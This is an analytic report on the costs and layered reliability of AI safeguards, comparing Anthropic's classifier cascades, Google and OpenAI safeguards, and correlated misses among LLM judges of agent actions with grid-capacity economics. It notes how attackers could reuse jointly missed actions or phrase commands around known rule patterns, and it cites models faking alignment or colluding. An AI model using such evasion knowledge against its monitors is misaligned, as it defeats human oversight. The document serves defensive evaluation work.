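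Lazard compares these totals with the ordinary LCOE of combined-cycle gas plants, $51 to $129 per megawatt-hour, and concludes that renewables remain broadly competitive. It adds no firming charge for the gas plants, although PJM credits them at well below 100%. The formula would add only about $3 per megawatt-hour for a PJM combined-cycle plant that runs 60% of the time and has the 78% rating Lazard lists. It would add about $22 for a peaking gas turbine that runs an eighth of the time and has a 63% rating.

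In Texas the charge for gas is harder to estimate. Lazard lists a rating of 89% for gas plants there, based on ordinary breakdown rates. ERCOT makes a further deduction in its simulations for plants failing together in extreme cold, but doesn't publish it separately.

The formula also puts solar at a disadvantage, because it includes the cost of enough backup to bring each megawatt of panels up to a full megawatt of reliable capacity. In Texas, a megawatt of panels generates 0.22 megawatts on average. A gas plant running 60% of the time would need only 0.37 megawatts of capacity to produce as much electricity, and ERCOT would credit it with 0.33 megawatts of reliable capacity. To match that, the solar farm would need 0.16 megawatts of backup rather than 0.83, and firming would cost about $11 per megawatt-hour. This seems a fairer comparison for choosing between two ways of producing the same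 amount of electricity.

Lazard cautions that $135 is not the price of constant power from a solar farm. The firming cost pays for other plants to be available when the grid is short. It doesn't pay for the electricity customers use every night or the fuel to generate it.

The consulting firm Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) reports the costs of energy and reliability separately in *RECOST Q3 2026* (2026), the first per megawatt-hour and the second per kilowatt of credited capacity. In its example, a battery costs $150 per kilowatt each year and earns $60 from energy sales and other services. Dividing the remaining $90 by an ELCC of 80% gives $112.50 per credited kilowatt. With PJM's latest rating of 57% for four-hour batteries, the same battery would cost $158 per credited kilowatt. E3 finds that wind and solar are usually the cheapest new sources of energy, while batteries and gas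 plants are more likely to be the cheapest sources of capacity.

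## What published cost figures for AI safeguards include

Published cost figures for an AI safeguard usually cover the extra computing and extra refusals of a single system. A grid planner, by comparison, can look up a power plant's levelized cost, as well as the price its electricity is likely to earn and the share of its capacity that can be counted on in a shortage. The best-documented safeguard costs are those of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

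*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported an inference overhead of 23.7% and a rise in refusals of 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an overhead of roughly 1% and a refusal rate of 0.05% for the January 2026 version. The newer version is an improvement, but the two sets of figures have different baselines.

### The 2025 version

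The 2025 system has two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote from a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden subjects. The goal was to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model to answer almost any forbidden question in a field.

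The 23.7% figure is an estimate based on list prices, not on measured computing use. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 Claude.ai exchanges and counted the tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The exchanges averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. The researchers then compared the price of running the main model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the price of running the classifiers, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.

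Sonnet then cost $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, while Haiku cost $0.80 per million read. At those prices, the main model costs 6.7 cents per exchange and the classifiers add 1.6 cents, an increase of 23.8%, which is almost exactly the published figure.

The result depends heavily on the mix of traffic. With 1,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the same classifiers would add only about 9%, because output tokens account for most of Sonnet's cost and the classifiers generate almost none. The 23.7% is therefore specific to Claude.ai's traffic, as a wind farm's levelized cost is specific to its site. List prices also include a profit margin, which may differ between the two models.

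Sharma and colleagues measured the rise in refusals on 5,000 real conversations. The rise of 0.38 percentage points amounts to 19 conversations, so a few more or fewer would have changed it noticeably. The classifiers also covered only chemical weapons. When they used the same method with a constitution for the wider range of weapons, the classifiers wrongly flagged about 1.74% of production traffic.

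The best evidence that the method works came from another system, an early prototype. Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and about 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for one without success. But the prototype refused 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For the later version, the paper reports only automated attacks, of which it blocked 95%, compared with 14% for Claude without classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the paper, clearly distinguishes the two systems. Quoting the thousands of hours of testing next to the 23.7% overhead wrongly treats them as results for the same system. Anthropic later reported that people it challenged to break the first-generation classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

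### How the 2026 version works

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first looked for weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could tell Claude to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", and a classifier that saw only the answer might let it through. The team therefore trained an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together. It was harder to fool but needed 50% more computing than the older pair of classifiers, so they looked for a way to run it less often.

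The resulting system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 in three steps:

1. A probe scores every exchange. It takes the model's internal activity from all its layers, computes a weighted sum for each token and keeps a moving average, so a single odd word won't set it off.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system escalates the exchange to a more expensive classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for this task.
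3. The system combines the two scores (final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score) and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic as a "shadow deployment", a trial alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05%, or about 50 in every 100,000 exchanges.

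Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because an escalated user still gets an answer unless the combined score is too high. The probe also requires almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on the version with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

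### The cost of escalation

The computing cost of such a cascade follows a simple formula:

cost = c₁ + e × c₂

Here c₁ is the cost of the cheap safeguard that checks every request, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one for each request it checks, and e is the share of requests escalated. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study. They count only harmless requests in e because they assume harmful ones are a negligible share of traffic.

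Before adopting the probe, Anthropic tried a cascade that began with a small classifier. It cost about a third as much as the Haiku classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the Haiku classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the two designs compare as follows:

| What checks every exchange | c₁ | e | e × c₂ | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 0.33 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Probe | about 0 | 5.5% | 0.055 | 0.055 |

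The probe cuts the cost of the cascade by a factor of about eight, which matches the reduction in the paper. Screening accounts for 77% of the cost with the small classifier, while almost all of the cost with the probe comes from the Haiku classifier.

The Haiku classifier's cost per request therefore depends on the probe's threshold. The classifier costs 1 unit for each exchange it reads, which averages out to 0.055 units for each exchange the service handles. If Anthropic lowered the threshold until the probe escalated 11% of traffic, that average would double without any change to the classifier.

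In the paper, a similar cascade stopped more attacks on a fixed set of test exchanges than the Haiku classifier alone, at a hundredth of the cost. This implies that the probe escalated about 1% of exchanges. In production it escalated 5.5%, so the cost per exchange was more than five times as high as in the test.

A classifier that processes fewer exchanges needs less computing, and only its training cost stays the same. The reverse is true of a gas plant, whose electricity gets more expensive per unit the less the grid needs it.

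Raising the probe's threshold saves money but lets more harmful exchanges through without a check by the stronger model. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that an attacker who can fool the weak model bypasses the strong one. An escalation rate is therefore informative only alongside the cascade's miss rate.

### Comparing the two versions

The 1% figure is for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a larger model than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the 2025 estimate used. At list prices, Opus 4 cost five times as much per token, so the 2025 classifiers would have added about 5% to its cost rather than 23.7%. Dividing 23.7 by 1 therefore doesn't show how much cheaper the classifiers became.

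The refusal figures aren't comparable either. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. But the 0.38 is the percentage-point increase in refused conversations compared with unguarded Claude, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the system flagged, some of which may have been harmful. The two systems also screened for different kinds of weapons.

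The paper has a fairer comparison, with Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the older design as the baseline:

| System | Computing, relative to the older design | Refusals in production | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 0.009 |
| Small classifier, then Haiku classifier | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.009 |
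| Probe, then Haiku classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.005 |

Computing fell by more than 96%, but refusals fell by only about a third, and the final system refuses slightly more than the two designs before it. Part of the reduction in computing came from an updated Haiku classifier and more efficient software around it, rather than from probes or cascades. Together, the new classifier and software cut computing to a third of what the original exchange classifier needed.

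A serious weakness here means an attack that gets usable answers to more than five of eight test questions. Testers found one such weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. They would have found between one and two in the same number of attempts at the rate for the cascade with the small classifier. This is too little evidence to show that the probe made the system stronger, but nothing suggests that the saving made it weaker.

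Stand-alone figures are useful for tracking how a technology's cost changes over time. Lazard's yearly series showed that solar farms were getting cheaper, and Anthropic's table shows the same for one company's classifiers, but neither can show which mix of plants or safeguards is best.

### Two other developers

Google DeepMind built a similar cascade to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes probes trained on the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it reads a prompt. The cascade allows prompts that score below a lower threshold on the probe, flags those that score above an upper one, and has a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the rest.

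The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using Gemini as a classifier. The cascade made slightly fewer weighted errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error overlap. By the formula, that cost implies that the probe escalates about 2% of prompts, but the paper reports about 8% in one place and about 3% in another. Escalated prompts may be shorter than average and therefore cost less, or the figures may describe different settings.

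Kramár and colleagues also show how much a threshold depends on judgment. They set theirs by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. With these weights, one probe design flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. With an earlier weighting, in which misses counted a fifth as much, the same design flagged 0.2% and missed 16.7%. With the final weights, the probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

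These results come from test sets, but they informed probes that Google has since added to Gemini.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, a model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16% of OpenAI's total computing. If that total includes everything needed to serve the product, safety reasoning added up to 19% to the other computing, which is the better figure for comparing overheads.

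OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of compute, then adjusts both as it learns about the risks, so the 16% figure is a high point rather than typical. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select content for Safety Reasoner, much like Anthropic's cascade.

All three companies have put these methods into products, which is good evidence that computing costs need not prevent developers from adopting safeguards. This was less obvious in 2025. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write that the older system's overhead and refusals had limited its use.

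### What the figures leave out

An inference overhead covers only running the safeguard, so it is more like a power plant's fuel bill than its levelized cost, which at least includes the cost of construction.

Developers also have to build safeguards and keep them up to date. *Constitutional Classifiers++* has 29 authors and describes four systems, each of which had to be trained and tested. A probe reads the activity of one particular model, so a new Claude model presumably needs a new probe. OpenAI writes that collecting examples for an ordinary classifier can be slow and costly, and that changing the policy requires retraining the classifier. Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts made training a probe 22 times as expensive. None of these statements includes a dollar amount.

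Development costs matter less when a service handles more requests. A hypothetical $5 million spent on development adds half a cent per request over a billion requests, but 50 cents per request over ten million.

Anthropic has disclosed more about testing by outsiders. It paid the people who attacked the 2025 prototype $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour of work. Skilled security testers normally charge far more, so the participants bore part of the cost. The 2026 system went through another 1,736 hours of attacks, with rewards of up to $35,000, and government institutes in Britain and the United States also tested versions of it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues say regular testing by people remains essential, so this cost recurs.

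Testing also has to cover the software around a classifier. During the attacks on the 2025 prototype, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Human review can cost more than any of the computing. In a service with a million exchanges a day, a 0.05% flag rate produces 500 flagged exchanges, which would take about 17 hours a day to check at two minutes each. Without the Haiku classifier, people would have to read everything the probe escalates, which would take more than 1,800 hours a day.

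Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that the company's safeguards team can investigate appeals from users whose accounts were closed. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. If each appeal took ten minutes, handling them all would have required about nine full-time staff. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) puts the number of bans in the first half of 2026 at 11.4 million, almost eight times as many. These counts cover every kind of ban, including bans for signing up from an unsupported country, so they can't be attributed to Constitutional Classifiers.

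False refusals are the hardest cost to put in dollars. Developers publish the rate, but the harm depends on who is refused and what they needed. An average rate also doesn't show how refusals vary by subject. Sharma and colleagues found a larger increase for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. If all 500 flagged exchanges in the example above were harmless and came from the 1% of traffic that concerns chemistry and biology, 5% of exchanges on those subjects would be wrongly refused, and other safeguards in the stack may refuse more.

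At 2025 list prices, the older classifiers cost about $16,000 in computing per million exchanges and caused about 3,800 extra refusals. By this rough calculation, the refusals cost more than the computing if each did more than about $4 of harm. The harm ranges from much less than that, for someone who rewords a casual question and gets an answer, to much more, for a researcher who loses an afternoon's work.

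## When safeguards miss the same cases

Published miss rates, like published costs, usually describe one safeguard at a time. The quickest way to get a miss rate for a whole stack is to multiply them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time, leaving a 1% risk, with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together in 0.1¹⁰ of cases, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail in the same cases, so the risk is 10% and nine of the ten add nothing.

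The two answers differ by a factor of a billion, and no test could confirm the lower one, because a developer would need tens of billions of harmful cases to observe a few joint failures. Butler and Finelli made the same objection about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, arguing that at very high levels of reliability, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Grid operators made a similar assumption about gas plants until severe cold disabled many plants at once.

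### The joint miss rate of two safeguards

If two safeguards have miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of harmful cases that gets past both is:

Joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The product p₁p₂ is the joint miss rate if the safeguards are independent, and the rest of the formula adjusts for any correlation, ρ (rho), between their misses. ρ is zero if a miss by one safeguard doesn't change the probability that the other misses the same case. It is 1 if they miss exactly the same cases, which is possible only if their miss rates are equal. A negative ρ means that each tends to catch what the other misses.

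| Correlation (ρ) | Joint miss rate if each misses 10% | Joint miss rate if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

If two safeguards each miss 10% of cases, a correlation of 0.1 between their misses almost doubles the joint miss rate compared with independent misses. If each misses 1%, the same correlation makes the joint rate about eleven times as high. Multiplying the individual miss rates to estimate the joint rate is therefore least reliable for the best safeguards.

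With three or more safeguards, the correlations between pairs no longer determine how many cases get past all of them. A developer has to run all the safeguards on the same cases and count the ones they all miss.

### Redundant software and shared mistakes

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method depends on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption statistically in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

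Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and their statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126.

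Students at both universities made some of the same mistakes. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Advocates of N-version programming criticized the experiment, but Knight and Leveson argue in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics' claims were inaccurate.

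Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They gave the original specification to five coding agents running 23 different models, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from several agents and in all three programming languages.

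In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained that programs written by teams with no contact can still fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone. They proved that separately written programs fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose 90% of harmful requests are plain and 10% are disguised. Two safeguards each miss 5% of the plain requests and 55% of the disguised ones, and within each group their misses are independent. Each safeguard misses 10% of requests overall. Together they miss 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55², or about 3.3%, instead of the 1% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. The correlation between their misses is 0.25, entirely because disguised requests are harder for both safeguards. If every request were disguised, the correlation would be zero,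 even though each safeguard would miss 55% of requests. A measured correlation therefore depends on the mix of test cases as well as on the safeguards.

Nuclear risk analysts use a simpler correction, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backup. If a pump fails once in 1,000 attempts to start it and the beta factor is 10%, the pump and its backup fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, rather than once in a million. In Dung and Mai's example, suppose 10% of each technique's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten. The stack then fails in at least 1% of cases, a hundred million times the rate obtained by multiplying the ten failure rates together.

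### A rule layer and four AI judges

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint misses for safeguards that check AI agents' actions. Before an agent runs a command or changes a file, each safeguard reads the proposed action and decides whether to stop it. Yang used 1,119 labeled actions. A safeguard should block 560 of them, including commands that destroy data or expose passwords. Another 379 are harmless, and 180 deserve a warning.

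One safeguard is a layer of 174 rules that each check the action's text for a pattern. The other four are "judges", general-purpose language models that read the action and give a verdict. Yang used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, they would have about six missed actions in common, or 1.1% of the total. They had 29 in common, or 5.2%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.43 between their misses.

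The rules alone missed 75 actions, or 13.4%, more than either of these judges. But the rules and Opus together missed seven, or 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their separate miss rates.

Haiku missed 49% of the dangerous actions that Opus missed, almost five times its usual rate. The rules missed 12% of them, about their usual rate. Adding Haiku to Opus therefore reduced misses only as much as adding an independent safeguard that misses 49% of all dangerous actions would have.

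### Counting independent layers

Yang converts joint miss rates into "multiplication-equivalent layers", the number of independent safeguards that would let through the same share of cases:

Equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the safeguards' individual miss rates, which for two safeguards is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so the pair is equivalent to 1.32 layers. The rules and Opus are equivalent to 2.06 layers, slightly better than the 2 expected if their misses were independent.

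The results also depend on how Yang counts a fourth kind of verdict. Besides allowing an action, warning about it or blocking it, a safeguard can ask for human review. The table gives the results with such requests counted as catches and as misses:

| Stack | Missed by all, of 560 (review is a catch) | Equivalent layers | Missed by all, of 560 (review is a miss) | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
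| Haiku + Opus | 29 | 1.32 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Three Claude judges | 26 | 1.47 | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 5 | 1.79 | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rules + Haiku | 9 | 1.94 | 14 | 1.86 |
| Rules + Opus | 7 | 2.06 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules + all four judges | 2 | 2.25 | 2 | 2.77 |

The rules combined with a single judge let through far fewer dangerous actions than three Claude judges did. If sending an action to review counts as a miss, the rules combined with Opus also missed fewer than all four judges together.

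The four-judge result changes so much because GPT-5.5 flagged 47 of the dangerous actions for review, while the other judges each flagged between 2 and 17. If review counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of dangerous actions and looks like by far the best judge. Its miss rate rises to 9.8%, much like the others', if review counts as a miss. Adding it to the three Claude judges seemed to catch 21 more actions, but eight of those were flagged for review.

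Counting a request for review as a catch makes sense if someone will look at the action in time and make the right decision. If nobody is available, the request protects no one unless the software holds the action back. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study can't show which count is more accurate. Counting requests as catches reversed five of the study's conclusions, always in favor of the judge that asked for review most often.

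The layer count itself can mislead when miss rates differ widely. Suppose one safeguard misses 50% of cases, another misses 5%, and the weaker one catches nothing that the stronger one misses. The joint miss rate is 5%, so the weaker safeguard is useless, but the formula gives 1.62 layers. Yang publishes this minimum score beside each result. For the rules and Opus it is only 1.06, so their score of about 2 does reflect misses that rarely overlap. (The beta factor has a different limitation: it doesn't show how many layers a stack is worth.)

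### What each addition caught

The clearest evidence in the study doesn't need the formula. Yang took each of the four possible stacks of three judges, added one more safeguard, and counted how many dangerous actions it caught that all three judges had missed. These results count review as a miss:

| Addition | Stand-alone miss rate | New catches in each of the four stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 17, 19, 22, 28 |
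| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 0, 3, 6, 13 |
| Basic list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 2, 3, 2, 2 |

The rule layer and the average judge missed about the same share of dangerous actions, but the rule layer caught far more of those that the other safeguards had missed. Even the list of 50 patterns, which is nearly useless alone, caught something the other safeguards had missed in every stack.

Yang then gave the rule layer an extra pack of rules for cloud services. The rule layer's stand-alone miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, a relative reduction of 20%, but none of the four stacks caught any additional actions. Almost all the pack's new catches were on one of the three collections of test actions, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. A developer who looked only at stand-alone figures would have expected a clear gain. Similarly, adding solar panels increases a grid's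 total output but doesn't help if the grid runs short only after sunset.

This one rule pack is enough to show that a lower stand-alone miss rate doesn't guarantee a safer stack. But it is a single case, and it changed only about 20 verdicts on dangerous actions, so it doesn't show that better rules are usually redundant.

The pack also exposed another weakness in the layer count. On that collection of actions, the score for the rules and Opus fell from 2.05 to 1.88, although the pair missed the same number of actions as before. The rules alone now missed fewer actions, but Opus also missed a larger share of those that remained. Someone maximizing the score might have rejected the pack as harmful, when it was only redundant for this stack.

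### How far Yang's results reach

The rules and Opus jointly missed only seven cases, so their joint miss rate is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 0.5% to 2.6%. The range for Haiku and Opus is about 3.5% to 7.3%. The two ranges don't overlap, which supports the contrast between rules and judges but doesn't show that rules and judges are independent. Before collecting the final data, Yang decided how close to independence a pair had to be to pass, and no pair passed after correction for multiple comparisons.

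The rules also did well partly because they suited the test collections. Yang built both, tuned the rules on one collection and patched them after they failed on another. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions on those two collections, but 53% on the remaining one, which covers cloud accounts, databases and other subjects they were not designed for. A safeguard with that miss rate would only roughly halve the number of dangerous actions that get past another safeguard, even if the two missed cases independently.

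Yang also ran the rules and the Claude judges on RedCode-Exec, another team's collection of risky commands. Every safeguard missed most of them. When rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between fully correlated and independent, and the misses of paired judges were more correlated than that. Much of the correlation seems to arise because some commands were hard for both rules and judges.

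None of these tests included an attacker trying to defeat the safeguards. An attacker who knew the 174 patterns could phrase a command to avoid all of them, and the stack would then be no better than its judges. A correlation measured on ordinary test cases is weak evidence of how the safeguards would perform against that attacker. Yang cites an earlier study by Alotaibi and colleagues that tested chatbot defenses against an adaptive attacker and found correlations between 0.30 and 0.75.

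The models also changed during the study. Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with Claude Opus 4.8, usually without notice. In a repeat with fixed versions, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5 in the main test. Although stand-alone miss rates changed this much, the judges were again strongly correlated with each other and not detectably correlated with the rules. This contrast is therefore more convincing than any particular miss rate in the study.

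### Why different models make the same mistakes

Choosing judges from different companies helped less than one might expect. Yang also tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three collections. With review counted as a miss, pairing it with each of the other four judges was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as pairing two Claude models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap outside safety. It compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. On this evidence, replacing two mediocre judges with two excellent ones could reduce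 misses but make the remaining ones overlap more.

But the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't a joint miss rate, which would measure how often both are wrong. A judge that must either stop or allow a dangerous action can be wrong only by allowing it, so what matters is how often two judges both allow the same one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often nine judges from seven model families made the same mistakes. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair.

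The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Kohli uses a standard formula from survey statistics to convert this into a number of independent votes:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With k = 9 judges and ρ = 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 2.6. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On a second set of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member, at 77.7% compared with 84.2%.

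Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so people disagreed about them too. But on the main set, Kohli attributes only 7% to 14% of the panel's shortfall to difficulty, measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. Yang attributes 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses to difficulty, measured by how many other safeguards missed the same action. The two studies differ in both their tasks and their measures of difficulty. Kohli's estimate may be too low, because the cases that are hard for language models aren't necessarily the ones that divide people. Neither study shows how much of the correlation would remain if all cases were equally hard.

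*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests that some shared misses may arise because companies train their models on overlapping public data, sometimes build them from the same base model, and test them on the same benchmarks. Models from separate companies can therefore have the same blind spots. Ghanem recommends measuring independence for each pair of systems instead of inferring it from who made them.

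Software that doesn't learn from data, such as a program that checks code for memory errors, avoids these shared influences, but it can find only the kinds of problem it was written to find. Yang's rules fit this description. Their misses were largely unrelated to the judges', and their miss rate on unfamiliar material was 53%.

### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

Dung and Mai ask the same question about alignment techniques, which aim to make a model safe through its training or design. They reasoned about which of seven conditions could cause each of seven techniques to fail, but ran no experiments.

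Three of the techniques are relatively cheap and fit the way companies already train models:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favors the answers they prefer.
- In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model does the rating, guided by written principles.
- In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.

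According to Dung and Mai, the same five conditions could cause all three to fail. AI capabilities might advance too far or too suddenly for the supervisor to keep up. A model might learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, might make a model behave badly in general. Judging an answer might be little easier than producing it, which would make the ratings unreliable. And a model that behaves well in training might behave differently in new situations.

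The other two conditions are a "safety tax", meaning a cost so high that developers skip the technique, and secret cooperation between AI systems. The safety tax is the main weakness of Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Dung and Mai also consider iterated amplification too expensive at present, because a person has to break each hard task into parts that weaker models can do.

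They are most interested in combining debate with representation engineering, which has different weaknesses. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but it fails if the debaters cooperate. Representation engineering finds patterns of internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty and changes them. A model that becomes deceptive early might evade it, but cooperation between systems doesn't affect it. In their table, the only condition that clearly defeats both techniques is dangerous behavior in new situations, which also threatens every other technique except Scientist AI.

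Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often favor a technique that fails in different conditions over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest. The joint-miss formula supports this. Suppose the existing safeguard misses 10% of cases. Adding a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.43 between their misses, reduces the joint miss rate to about 4.9%. Adding an independent safeguard that misses 40% reduces it to 4%.

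But the correlation can't be calculated from a list of shared weaknesses, because two techniques might share five weaknesses that almost never matter, or only one that causes most failures. The entries are also debatable. In their table, for instance, Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as not prone to deception or secret cooperation, but in the text they say it may be prone to both. They call their analysis exploratory, and it is probably useful for suggesting which combinations are worth testing.

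### What a correlated layer is still worth

Layering can still help when safeguards miss many of the same cases. The correlation between Haiku and Opus was high, but adding either judge to the other cut missed actions from 59 to 29. If each safeguard in a stack can block an action by itself, adding another can't increase the share of dangerous actions that get through, provided the others keep working as before. But it can block more harmless actions.

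Knight and Leveson likewise wrote that their own experiment showed only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicted, not that it was useless. They suggested that using more versions might make up the difference.

The repetition with coding agents supports them. Ron and colleagues formed every group of three from their 48 programs and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. Much of the fall came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Voting helped much less with mistakes that many programs shared. About one program in twenty failed more than 429 times, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

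*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much of the theoretical benefit of majority voting is achieved in practice. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. A majority vote of five solutions raised the share of problems solved correctly from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if failures were independent. When all the solutions came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

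Eckhardt and Lee calculated a similar loss, assuming that a few inputs were much harder than the rest. A majority vote among five versions cut failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction would have been more than a hundred thousandfold if the versions had failed independently. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion took seventeen versions, whereas five would have been enough with independent failures.

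These results are for majority votes, which can make matters worse when most of the voters share a mistake. This is why Kohli's nine judges did worse together than the best of them did alone. A stack in which any safeguard can block misses a dangerous action only if every safeguard misses it. At least one of Kohli's judges was right on 94.9% of the 1,000 sentence pairs, compared with 72% for the majority. If the judges had been looking for dangerous actions and any one of them could have blocked, the stack would have kept much of that advantage, but it would also have had every judge's false alarms.

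Deliberate misuse weakens the case for correlated layers more than accidents do. The joint miss rate of 5.2% for Haiku and Opus applies if dangerous actions arrive in the same mix as Yang's test cases. Someone who discovers one of the 29 actions that both judges missed can use it repeatedly and may find others by making small changes to it.

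## When safeguards change one another's costs and effects

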